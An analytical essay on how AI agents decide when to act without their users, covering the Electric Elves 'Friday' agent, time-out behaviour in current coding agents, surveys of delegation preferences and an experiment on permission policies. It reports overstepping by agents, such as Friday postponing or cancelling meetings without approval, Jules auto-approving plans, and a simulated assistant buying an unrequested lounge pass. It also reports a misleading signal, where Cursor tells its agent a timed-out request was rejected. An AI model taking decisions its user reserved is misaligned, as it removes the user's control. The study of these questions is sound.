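Suppose that the professor may be late for a meeting, and her agent has to find out whether to postpone it. Her decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6, because it may guess wrongly. Each minute without a decision costs 0.5. Her reply times follow an exponential distribution, which means that she is just as likely to answer in the next minute however long the agent has already waited. Scerri and colleagues make the same assumption about replies. They estimate that users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box at their workstation and an hour to answer on a Palm. (Deciding whether to give a presentation took about two days.)

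| | Decide now (A) | Ask and wait (H) | Ask, then decide after 5 minutes, H(5)A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reply time 5 minutes | 6 | 7.5 | 6.95 |
| Mean reply time 60 minutes | 6 | −20 | 3.9 |
| Mean reply time 60 minutes, agent's decision worth −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

At her desk, she takes five minutes on average to answer, so asking and waiting is worth 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. With the five-minute time-out, there is a 63% chance that she answers in time and a 37% chance that the agent decides. The average wait is 3.16 minutes, so asking is worth 0.632 × 10 + 0.368 × 6 − 0.5 × 3.16 = 6.95.

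The five-minute time-out is never the best choice in this table. In the first two rows, its value is 6 + p(4 − 0.5m), where m is the mean reply time in minutes and p is the chance of a reply before the time-out. If m is below eight, a longer time-out is always better, so the agent should wait until she answers. If m is above eight, any wait lowers the value, so the agent should not have asked. When she is at her desk, the agent should keep waiting even after five minutes without a reply, because the expected wait is still another five minutes, which subtracts 2.5, and her answer would improve the decision by 4.

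A time-out makes sense if the agent doesn't know where the user is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she is at her desk and a 20% chance that she is away with her Palm. Asking and waiting with no time-out is worth 2 on average, deciding immediately is worth 6, and asking, waiting five minutes and then deciding (H(5)A) is worth about 6.3. Five minutes without a reply lowers the chance that she is at her desk from 80% to about 62%, so the agent is right to stop waiting.

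The last row of the table is like Tambe's meeting with the director, where a wrong guess by the agent does serious harm. Whether the agent decides now, waits for an answer or uses a time-out of any length, the result is −20. Suppose the agent can also postpone the meeting by an hour, which lowers the result by 3 but means that waiting during that hour does no further harm. There is a 63% chance that the user replies in that time. If the agent postpones, asks, and decides only if the user doesn't reply within the hour, the expected result is 0.632 × 10 − 0.368 × 20 − 3, or about −4, which is still bad but much better than −20. In the first two rows, where the agent's decision is worth 6, postponing would not be worthwhile.

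### When to take back a decision and when to buy time

Scerri and colleagues state three general results, or lemmas. The first is that a strategy should end with the agent deciding if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected cost of waiting longer is greater than the amount by which the user's decision would be better than the agent's. If wait costs grow at a steady rate and the chance of a reply never changes, the comparison has the same result at every moment, so an agent that was right to ask is also right to keep waiting. But wait costs can also accelerate. For example, ten people in a meeting room probably lose patience faster the longer they sit there. In such cases, the agent may eventually reach a point where it should act even though the user would decide better.

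The second lemma is that buying time is worthwhile if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than its price. In the last row of the example, the hour reduces the expected wait cost by about 19 for a price of 3. Assuming that wait costs rise exponentially, Scerri and colleagues found that buying time helped most when the chance of a prompt reply was neither very high nor very low. A user who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time, and one who is very unlikely to answer probably won't use it.

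According to the third lemma, any number of delays can be best for some combination of reply times, harm from waiting and decision quality, so no single number is right for every situation. If the professor has not replied by the end of the hour, her agent faces the same choice as before, and another hour is again worth about 19 to it. If the harm from each delay is only 3, the agent should keep postponing until she answers, so it can reach 50 postponements by a calculation that looks sensible at each step. The mistake is to assume that every delay does the same harm. A third postponement annoys people much more than the first, and the agent has to include that in its plan.

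To test whether such strategies would be useful outside their own office, Scerri and colleagues generated random cases with 3 to 25 people or agents who could make a decision. In 70% of the cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to whoever would make it best and leave it with them. Giving that person a brief chance to decide before the agent acted usually worked best when the harm grew quickly. The harm grew exponentially in every case, which favours taking a decision back, so the 70% figure may not hold where waiting does less harm.

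### From strategies to a working agent

Friday could not commit to one strategy at the start because users moved around. Someone who would take an hour to answer on her Palm might be back at her desk in ten minutes. The group therefore implemented the strategies with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. The designer lists the possible situations (states), the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward or penalty for each step. An algorithm then finds the action in each state with the highest expected total reward, including rewards and penalties from later steps.

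For each meeting, the process had 2,800 states, defined by factors such as where the user was, whether she had replied, how long remained until the meeting, and whether anyone had already moved it. Friday could ask her, wait, postpone the meeting by different amounts, or tell the others that she would or would not attend. Waiting could be best when the meeting was a long way off, since she would later have a better idea of whether she would be late. Asking by mobile phone carried a larger penalty than asking through a dialog box. The penalty for a postponement depended on its length, the number of people attending, and how often Friday had already moved the meeting, and a fourth postponement was effectively forbidden. Users could also rule out particular actions.

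In one of the resulting policies, Friday asks its user, waits if she doesn't reply, and then, if she still seems unlikely to arrive, postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without her approval. The next table shows some of the expected utilities that Scerri and colleagues calculated for simple strategies, and the strategy that Friday followed.

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Friday's strategy |
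|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small meeting, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Large meeting, in her office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large meeting, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |

The enormous losses from waiting indefinitely come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so they aren't realistic estimates of harm. The differences between the other columns are more informative. For a small meeting, asking and then deciding is worth more than twice as much as deciding immediately. If the user is away and has a passive role in a large meeting, asking first is worth no more than deciding immediately, because she probably won't answer before the penalty grows too large.

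Apart from the postponements at the start, Friday's strategies closely matched those that scored best in the simple calculation. But both used the designers' estimates of costs and reply times, so the match suggests that the designers implemented their model correctly. It doesn't show whether users would have agreed with the estimates.

Friday often postponed a meeting twice to reduce its own uncertainty before it asked its user anything. The model's penalty for a delay accounts for the inconvenience to the other participants, but not for the user's wish to decide for herself when her meetings take place. If she has reserved that decision, the agent oversteps by postponing the meeting, even when it does so to give her time to answer.

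The group also varied the penalties in the model and counted the states in which Friday would ask. Friday asked most when the penalty for postponing a meeting was intermediate. It seldom asked when the penalty was small, because a mistake did little harm, or when it was very large, because Friday could be confident that it should leave the meeting alone. It also asked less as the expected reply time increased, and when that time was long enough, it made every decision itself. The users who are slowest to reply therefore give up the most authority, possibly without intending to. The model treats a busy professor who wants to keep a decision much like one who is happy to let it go.

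### Seven months of use

Ten people in the group used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Their Friday agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own, and users made the rest by hand.

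According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the four failures recurred after the new design replaced the decision trees. The new design penalized wrong cancellations so heavily that Friday asked before cancelling. It also scored one long postponement higher than many short ones. When a user had not answered and Friday's decision was likely to be poor, Friday could get more time for a reply instead of guessing. Its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

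This is encouraging, but the system's own developers made the comparison, and they changed several things at once between the two periods. The new Friday had an explicit penalty for every kind of mistake and could also plan several steps ahead. The large penalty for cancelling might have been enough to save the director's meeting without any elaborate strategy. Scerri and colleagues also found it hard to judge whether Friday's decisions were the best available, because users' feedback was subjective.

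One task did not need the elaborate method. The agents chose presenters for research meetings by auction. Each Friday bid on its user's behalf, and the agent running the auction decided when to stop waiting for bids. That agent chose the presenter in five of the seven auctions, and the human team leader chose in the other two, in exceptional circumstances such as a guest's first visit. Bids arrived in much the same pattern each time and the harm from waiting did not change, so the group replaced the decision process with three lines of code for the strategy HA. In a test on three past auctions, the simple version closed each one within a few hours of the original closing time. An agent may therefore need a different strategy for each situation only if the harm from waiting or the reply times vary a lot.

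Users came to depend on the agents. They sent few emails about late meetings, and they ordered so many lunches through Friday that the owner of a local Subway restaurant wondered about marketing to computers. But some preferred to arrive at meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Users also felt they had less privacy, because the system monitored their location and posted it on a web page. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) later counted privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons in a retrospective also titled *Electric Elves*.

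It's odd for someone to hurry because of what her own assistant might do, and the model doesn't count this as a drawback, though arriving early may have been good for the meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that most users felt comfortable with their agents, which made no catastrophically bad decisions in this period. They did not measure whether users trusted Friday more on the decisions it made well. The users were members of a computer science group and included the system's designers, who knew far more than an ordinary office worker about why a meeting had moved.

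Friday also had poor information about its users. It used a person's location to judge whether she would attend a meeting, so it could not distinguish someone working late in her office from someone about to leave for the meeting. The model treated a user's reply as correct and each decision as separate, but, as Scerri and colleagues acknowledge, a user who is sent five questions at once is less likely to answer any of them quickly. Success in one office also did not guarantee success in another. Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) write in *Beyond the Elves* that a related set of travel-monitoring agents had problems when it went into use at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

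### How current agents treat silence

Coding agents now have a similar problem. A developer starts a job that should take an hour, goes to lunch, and returns to find that the agent asked a question in the first minute and then waited for an answer. The developer has lost an hour of work, but guessing might have done more damage, depending on the question.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks multiple-choice questions through a dialog, and for a time it carried on if the user did not answer. Thariq, the Anthropic developer who maintains the feature, explained on the forum Hacker News that questions had been unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Thariq had not designed them as a safety check but realised that some users had come to treat them as one, and apologised for letting the agent continue without an answer before announcing the change or making it opt-in. Some users sympathised with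 the aim because they had lost hours to questions they missed. Another valued the dialog as a last defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

In July 2026, Anthropic made waiting the default again. Users can still set a time-out, such as 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, after which Claude Code takes whichever option is already selected in the dialog (Tsukuboshi, 2026, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*). The five-minute setting is essentially the H(5)A rule that failed in the first Electric Elves design. The user at least chooses this rule, but one setting covers both trivial and serious questions. Tsukuboshi recommends leaving the time-out off for work that is likely to involve important decisions.

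Developers who build their own applications on the same software have a different option. According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent that asks a question or requests permission, for example to delete files, pauses until the application returns a response. The Chinese edition of the guide, *处理批准和用户输入* ("Handling approvals and user input"), adds that a request can stay open indefinitely. If the user may take longer to answer than the program can reasonably keep running, the application can "defer" the request, shut the program down and resume from the saved session later. The work still stops, but the agent does not make a decision that belongs to the user.

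Google's coding agent, Jules, does the opposite. It shows the user a plan before it writes code, but if she navigates away, it eventually approves the plan itself, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. A second agent now checks plans that no human reviews. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) credits this check with a 9.5% reduction in task failures. In terms of the Electric Elves model, the second agent improves the quality of the decisions Jules makes without the user. Google does not explain in the announcement how it measured failure, and a plan can succeed technically while doing something the user would have rejected.

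Refusing by default is not always cautious either. In Cursor, another coding tool, a question pauses the agent until the user answers or skips it, according to a reply in the forum thread *Freezes on "Asking Questions" During Long Runs*. But a request to switch modes expires after 15 seconds. If this happens while the user is in another window, Cursor tells the agent that she rejected the switch, according to a reply in *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. She may then lose a planning step she had asked for. The agent is also misinformed about what she wants, which would be worse for one that learns from her answers, as Maes's did. Cursor could instead tell the agent that she had not answered, which would be more accurate and would let the agent ask again.

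OpenAI's Codex can attach a time limit to a question, after which the program running Codex may settle the question without the user. In *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a post on a software vendor's blog, Mercer (2026) reports that users were still requesting a setting to turn this off at the end of July 2026. Mercer argues that silence should never count as consent to a destructive action, a new permission or a change in the scope of the work. This rule is sensible for actions that could do serious harm that is hard to undo. For an easily reversed choice, such as the name of a draft file, waiting would waste the user's time, so an agent can reasonably carry on and tell the user what it chose.

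## Which decisions do people want to keep for themselves?

Mercer's rule about silence protects users from destructive actions, but people also keep decisions that are neither destructive nor difficult. A user may keep a decision because the agent might make it badly, because a mistake would be serious or impossible to undo, or because she values making it herself.

To see what happens to these reasons as agents improve, suppose that an agent proposes an action and its user can approve or correct it. Let e be the probability that the proposal is wrong, r the share of wrong proposals she catches, L the loss from a mistake, v the value to her of making the decision, and k the cost of her time. Keeping the decision is worthwhile when

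e × r × L + v > k

The next table uses invented values for three of the professor's decisions, with r at 80% and k at 1. The last three columns show what she gains by keeping each decision, after subtracting k.

| Decision | L | v | Agent wrong 5% of the time | Wrong 0.5% | Wrong 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a weekly seminar | 50 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Cancel on a major donor | 1,000 | 0 | 39.0 | 3.0 | −0.9 |
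| Cancel on a student | 10 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

She can stop checking the agent's decisions about the seminar once it is wrong only 0.5% of the time. A better agent offends the donor less often, but each offence still costs 1,000, so that decision is worth checking for much longer. In theory she could stop when the agent errs once in 10,000 cases, but she would need about 30,000 cases without a mistake to be 95% confident that it was that reliable, and no professor has that many donors. Her wish to decide about the student does not depend on the error rate, e, because a more competent agent does not change how much she values making that decision herself.

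### What people say they would delegate

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) was an early attempt to measure these preferences across many tasks. It calls the extent to which people want AI involved in a task "delegability". Lubars and Tan expected this to depend on the person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and the person's trust in the AI. They collected about 1,000 survey responses on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each respondent rated one of 100 tasks, either as something they would do themselves or as something they would ask another person, such as a doctor, to do. They then chose whether the task should be done without AI, led by a person with AI help, led by AI in consultation with a person, or fully automated.

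In Lubars and Tan's survey, respondents most often wanted a person to lead and AI to help. No task had an average rating closest to full automation. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the machine's ability (0.52 for personal tasks and 0.59 for the others), followed by trust that the AI would act in line with the respondent's values (0.48 and 0.52). People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. After correction for the number of tests, willingness to delegate had no significant correlation with any measure of risk or motivation.

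The correlation between trust and delegation may overstate how much competence matters. Respondents rated their trust and chose a degree of delegation on the same short form, and someone happy to hand over a task is likely to report trusting the machine with it. A correlation across 100 tasks can also hide individual tasks where something else matters more. Respondents rated the AI almost as able to read a bedtime story to their child (3.2 out of 5) as to schedule an important business meeting (3.6), and they thought that failure at the meeting would do more harm. Yet they wanted much less AI involvement in the story (1.8 on the four-point delegation scale) than in the meeting (3.0). They also had a much stronger wish to do the story themselves (4.8) than the meeting (2.6). Only five people rated each of these tasks, but a more capable AI probably wouldn't persuade parents to hand over the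 bedtime story.

Respondents also disagreed about which personal tasks to delegate, and their answers varied almost as much as random ones would. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the most contentious tasks.

Tasks from people's own jobs may give a better idea of what they would really hand over. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that can be done on a computer. They also asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks. Both groups used the Human Agency Scale, which grades how much a task needs a person:

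| Level | Human involvement |
|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task alone |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to do its best |
| H3 | Person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on about a quarter. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only occupation whose members mostly chose H5. Of the ten occupations where workers and experts disagreed most, experts rated five mainly H1, meaning they thought agents could do the work alone. Experts also rated computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents mainly H1.

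Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' ratings as how much involvement they want, but the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who loves a task but thinks an agent could do it effectively alone should answer H1. The 47.5% may therefore partly reflect disagreement between workers and experts about what agents can do. The experts were also judging the systems of early 2025, and current agents are much more capable.

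Another survey question asked workers how much they would want an AI system to do a task completely if it could. The average answer was above the midpoint of the scale for only 46.1% of tasks. Workers wanted less automation for tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28), and their answers correlated only weakly with experts' views of what AI could do (0.17). In arts, design and media, the average was above the midpoint for only 17.1% of tasks. One worker in that field wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but specified "No content creation."

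Workers also wanted less automation where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). Someone who keeps a task to protect her salary may not value the decisions in it, and might gladly delegate it if her job were safe. The professor has no such worry about her calendar. A rating for a whole task also doesn't show which parts a person wants to keep. A credit analyst might let an agent go through an applicant's accounts but insist on judging the risk of the loan herself.

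### Which features predict the autonomy people accept

If people's preferences depended on a few features of a task, designers could choose a suitable level of autonomy for a new one without surveying everybody again. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, tested this idea for cars. They asked 126 licensed drivers, mostly in Germany, how much autonomy they would accept for 14 functions. At level 0 the driver acts without support, at level 1 the car makes suggestions, at level 2 it acts with approval, at level 3 it acts unless the driver vetoes it, and at level 4 it simply acts. These are some of the average preferences:

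| Function | Average preferred level |
|---|---|
| Provide a weather update | 2.77 |
| Adapt the ambient lighting | 2.48 |
| Select a parking space | 1.71 |
| Overtake the vehicle ahead | 1.48 |
| Send a text message | 1.15 |
| Change the song | 1.11 |
| Start a movie | 0.53 |

On average, drivers would give the car more freedom to overtake than to change the song. Physical danger can't explain this, because a badly chosen song doesn't hurt anyone. Drivers may want to choose their own music. Zepf and colleagues suggest that low autonomy ratings partly reflect a wish to stay in charge, although they note that people also preferred less autonomy for unfamiliar functions, such as watching a movie in the car.

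The drivers also rated each function on 12 features. The best predictors of their preferences were the function's safety risk, its potential to improve safety, and its social risk, such as embarrassment. Drivers accepted less autonomy where they saw a physical or social risk and more where the function might make them safer. Urgency and repetitiveness did not measurably improve the predictions. The result for repetitiveness is a little surprising, since workers in the US survey often gave it as a reason for wanting automation.

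To test how well the features worked for a new function, the researchers trained models on 13 functions and had them predict preferences for the fourteenth. The models ranked the functions fairly well, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.73 between predicted and actual average preferences. They predicted individual drivers' choices poorly, doing only slightly better than a rule that selected every level for everybody. About 20% of the variation in preferences was between functions and 20% between people. The remaining 60% came from individuals' preferences about particular functions and from noise. A designer could use the features to choose a sensible default, but would still need to find out whether a particular driver minds the car changing her music.

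### What people hand over when they have the choice

People do not always behave as they say they would, so it helps to watch them choose. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) built a website management system in which users could do tasks themselves through ordinary pages or ask an AI assistant to do them. They gave 73 undergraduates the same 16 tasks, such as editing a post, viewing a list of users or deleting a user. One group had only the ordinary pages, a second could use either method, and a third had instructions to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

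The researchers expected people to use the assistant less for riskier operations. Students with access to it averaged 0.39 chat messages per task for reading records, 0.39 for deleting them, 0.35 for creating them and 0.25 for updating them. These differences were not statistically significant, and deletion, the most destructive operation, had one of the highest averages. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in chat use. Some students asked the assistant for help on many tasks and others hardly at all, even in the group told to rely on it.

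These results don't show that people are happy to let agents decide what to delete, because the researchers had already told the students which kind of record to delete. The students delegated the work of carrying out a decision more than the decision itself. They were also working in a system built for the experiment, where a wrong deletion would have done them little harm. Counting messages doesn't show whether students made their requests carefully and checked the results. Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive.

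The experiment does show why people might delegate even when it saves no time. Students told to rely on the assistant averaged 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10.0 for those without it, but did not finish significantly faster. The researchers recommend confirmations, previews and reversible operations whenever the assistant acts, because designers cannot assume that users will avoid delegating risky operations. That seems wise even on this evidence, since a preview takes little effort and can prevent a harmful deletion.

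### What people will pay to keep control

None of these studies can isolate the value people place on deciding for themselves, because people who keep a task may simply expect to do it better. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) separated that value from the expectation of doing better by measuring people's expectations first. Their 2012 working paper describes the design in detail.

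Each participant had a quiz to take and an anonymous partner with a different quiz. She saw each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person assigned it would answer correctly. The payment rule made honest estimates the most profitable. She learned only after making these estimates that she would also choose between pairs of bets. One bet in each pair paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed her two estimates but not the questions, so she had no new reason to change her mind about the odds.

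Suppose she had put her own chance at 40% and her partner's at 45%. If she bet on herself, she would give up an average of $1 (5% of $20). Overconfidence cannot explain that choice, because the comparison already uses her own estimates, even if they are inflated. Risk aversion cannot explain it either, because both bets pay the same amount, so she should take the one she thinks is more likely to win.

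In the published results, participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, but would have done so 56.4% of the time if they had always followed their own estimates. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control. In the working paper, whose percentages differ somewhat, this came to between $0.62 and $1.19 per bet. Participants mostly gave up money when the two chances were close, and almost always took the better bet when the chances differed by more than 20 percentage points.

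Individual premiums varied widely around the average. On the stricter of two methods in the working paper, 45 of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule showed no premium, 18 would pay to keep control, and six would pay to avoid it.

Owens and colleagues also tested whether participants avoided betting on their partners because they knew less about them than about themselves. They showed some participants how their partner had done on a practice quiz, how confident the partner was, and how many earlier participants had answered the question correctly. With all this information, participants bet on themselves only 0.4 percentage points more often than their estimates implied, down from 4.4 points. But a few participants who often bet against themselves had pulled this figure down, and the average premium per person rose. The results are mixed, but uncertainty about the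 partner may explain part of the premium.

Participants in this experiment chose whose performance to depend on, which is not quite the same as choosing who makes a decision. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) studied something closer to ordinary delegation. Participants could keep the right to choose a project and the effort to put into it, or pass that right to a partner. They stated the least effort they would require from the partner before delegating. At that minimum, keeping the decision and delegating should have been equally attractive. The two options were then turned into plain lotteries, with no decision attached, and the same participants put a cash value on each. Most people valued the delegation lottery more highly, so they had been demanding extra money to give up the decision. Attitudes to risk do not explain the gap, since the same person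 valued both lotteries.

These experiments make it very likely that some people value control for its own sake. They are weaker evidence of how much control people will want over an AI agent. In both, the alternative was depending on another person, and people may feel differently about software that they can instruct and correct. The quiz participants also had to answer their own questions whichever bet they chose, so betting on the partner saved them no work, whereas saving work is the main attraction of an office agent. If the professor values her time at $30 an hour, a premium of $1.19 is worth less than two and a half minutes of it. She would be unlikely to spend longer than that rearranging a seminar just because she likes doing it herself.

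The premium might be larger outside the laboratory for other reasons. Seeing the odds on the screen seems to have discouraged people from paying for control. In a version of the experiment that showed participants the questions instead of the estimates, they bet on themselves in about 65% of choices, compared with 60% in the main version. Someone using an agent rarely sees what she loses by keeping a decision. Quiz questions also mean little to the people answering them. The professor may want to speak to her student before cancelling because she feels responsible for him, and an agent can't infer how much that matters to her from the price people put on a $20 bet.

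## How can users tell an agent which decisions are theirs?

If the professor wants to speak to her student before anyone cancels on him, she has to let her agent know. She can write a rule before it starts work, approve or reject each action, or let the agent learn from her behaviour. She can only write a rule for a case she foresees. Approving actions one by one requires her to be available and pay attention each time. Letting the agent learn takes less effort on her part, but it needs examples and may draw the wrong lesson from them.

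### Constraints in Electric Elves

In Electric Elves, Friday planned using its designers' estimates of costs and probabilities. Scerri and colleagues thought users might know some of these things better, such as how reliably they would reply, but would struggle to express them as rewards and probabilities, so they built a tool that let users enter constraints instead. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to noon, which kept lunchtime free. A user who knew she would always decide for herself when she was in her office at meeting time could forbid every action in that situation except asking her.

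Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, argue that people want guarantees of safety that may go beyond the agent's own idea of the best plan. A user could forbid a state (such as a meeting at noon), forbid an action in a state, require a state, or require an action. If she forbids the state s_f, the agent may only follow a policy P for which

Pr(s_i →* s_f | P) = 0

This means an agent that starts in state s_i and follows P has no chance of ever reaching s_f. It must reach a required state with probability one. If an action is banned in some state, the agent can either avoid that state or do something else there.

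A prohibition can also rule out earlier actions that might lead to the forbidden outcome. Suppose the professor has forbidden noon meetings, and her agent is trying to move a seminar out of a cramped room. The agent must first give up the room, and then its only option is to accept whatever slot the booking system assigns, which is at noon one time in fifty. Because of that chance, the agent may not accept a slot. Giving up the room would therefore leave it with no permitted action, so it may not do that either.

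A high penalty works differently from a prohibition. Suppose the larger room is worth 5 and the designer has set a penalty of 100 for a noon meeting. If the risk of a noon meeting is 1 in 50, the expected penalty is 100/50 = 2, so the agent takes the room. A penalty of 1,000 would stop it, but only until a room worth more than 20 became available. Scerri and colleagues saw this in their own model. A third postponement of the same meeting normally carried a very high penalty, but when they sufficiently raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, the agent began to postpone a third time. With constraints, the agent first rules out anything forbidden, then satisfies as many requirements as it can, and only then compares expected utilities, so no benefit can justify breaking a prohibition.

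A constraint therefore suits some decisions and is wasteful for others. If the professor merely dislikes meeting at noon, she should not have to keep a cramped room to avoid a one-in-fifty chance of a noon meeting, but she probably should if she collects her child from school then. The guarantee also holds only if the agent's model of the world is right. If the designers forgot that a colleague could move the meeting, the agent may calculate that the probability of a noon meeting is zero and still end up with one.

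Users did not write many of these rules. Scerri and colleagues pooled the rules from all the users and had ten different ones, more than any single user was able or willing to supply. Together, the ten eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the test and cut the average number of actions available in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. The agent still had to plan which of those actions to take. If one rule required what another forbade, the agent obeyed the prohibition by default and could tell the user about the clash.

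### Rules about when to ask

At about the same time, Myers and Morley (2001), in *Directing Agent Communities*, developed a language for writing rules to supervise a whole team of agents. Their test system, TIGER, simulated trucks and helicopters gathering information after a hurricane in Central America. Each vehicle's agent could act on its own unless the human supervisor had told it otherwise. The supervisor could change the rules while the agents worked.

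Myers and Morley distinguish between permission and consultation. Under a permission requirement, such as "Obtain permission before abandoning survey tasks with Priority > 3," the agent picks an action and the supervisor approves or rejects it. Under a consultation requirement, such as "Consult when selecting locations for staging bases," the supervisor makes the choice. If the professor has reserved decisions about canceling on students, an agent that needs her permission will show her only the cancellation it has picked. An agent that has to consult her will let her choose which student's meeting to give up, or decide to move something else.

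TIGER's supervisor could also tell agents how to work, for example to keep two helicopters in reserve for evacuations. Instructions like this can leave an agent with no permitted option. *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (Myers and Morley, 2002) gives the example of a rule to take on medical emergencies that involve more than five people. If such an emergency arises when every vehicle is busy, the agents cannot respond, but the rule forbids them to ignore it, and the supervisor obviously wanted somebody to go. Myers and Morley let an agent drop a troublesome rule or change what it was already doing, such as by freeing a vehicle.

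Myers and Morley point out that rules about when to ask do not conflict in this way. The supervisor deals with each hard case when it arises, so such rules are easy to write, but they do not settle any of these cases in advance.

### Learning from what users do

The earliest Friday agents learned how their users dealt with running late, and a check-box let users say whether their agent should ask for confirmation in similar situations. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes a two-week trial with five people and reports results for two of the more experienced users. One user's agent made no further errors after ten meetings, and the user gave it full autonomy. The other user chose a different remedy for almost every meeting, and that agent kept making mistakes, so the user did not let it make any decisions on its own.

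Both users seem to have judged their agents sensibly, one based on 20 decisions and the other on 10. But an agent of this design later cancelled the director's meeting. The agent and its user had learned very little about rare, important meetings from ten ordinary ones. A rule would have worked from the first day if someone had thought of it.

The check-box was a good idea because it separated what a user would choose from whether she wanted to make the choice herself. An agent that watches only her choices can't tell these apart. If the professor approves every cancellation her agent proposes, it may conclude that she no longer needs to see them, when she has been phoning each student before approving it. The decisions she most wants to keep may also be very predictable, and so the easiest for an agent to learn.

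### An experiment with rules, approvals and automated review

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment from August 2026 that compared rules with approvals. Yan fixed the outcomes, exclusions and main analyses before collecting the data. US adults who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and tidying up. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven were overreach. For example, the user had asked for a ride to the airport but not for a $25 lounge pass.

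There were three groups:

- The approval group allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- The review group decided on ten actions. Before the study, a language model had compared each action with the user's request, allowed eight, and referred the rest to the participants. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach.
- The policy group first wrote a permission policy with four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

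Yan received 121 complete submissions and excluded eight under the preregistered criteria, which concerned completion time and survey responses. That left 113 participants.

| | Approval | Review | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

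The policy group blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, its rate was 20.1 percentage points below the approval group's (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points below the review group's (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from the approval group remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. On average, each person in the policy group allowed about 1.4 more of the seven unrequested actions than each person in the approval group. All three groups let the assistant complete nearly all the work they had asked for.

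The rules did not bring the other expected benefits either. They cut prompts by about 40% compared with approving everything, but writing them took roughly half a minute, and the total saving of 13 seconds was not statistically reliable. The rules would probably save time over a longer period, since users would write them only once. The policy group's outcomes did not match participants' earlier preferences any better than the review group's did. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects her.

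One weakness is how participants ended up in the policy group. Yan assigned people at random at first, then recruited more for the policy group alone because it was much smaller than the others. The later recruits did not create the result, because in the initial sample of 94, people who wrote policies already blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved each action (9.8 to 40.2), and 19.0 points less than the review group (4.4 to 33.5). But only 16 of those 94 people were in the policy group, when an even split would have put about 31 there. If people assigned to write policies were more likely to quit before the end, those who remained may have differed from the other groups from the start.

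### Why the rules gave so little protection

Most of the rules participants wrote left them to decide each time. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The assistant carried out 148 of the 245 unrequested actions in this group. Participants had personally approved 133 of those, and the other 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule. "Never" rules blocked another 31.

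Yan offers two explanations for the popularity of "ask". One is that the categories were too broad. Spending, sending and deleting each included both requested and unrequested actions, so "never" could block useful work, as it did 11 times. The other is that participants were setting rules for cases they had not yet seen. Before the simulated day, all participants had said how they wanted the assistant to handle two examples from each category. When a policy participant's two answers differed, she usually chose "ask" as the rule for that category (53 of 66 cases).

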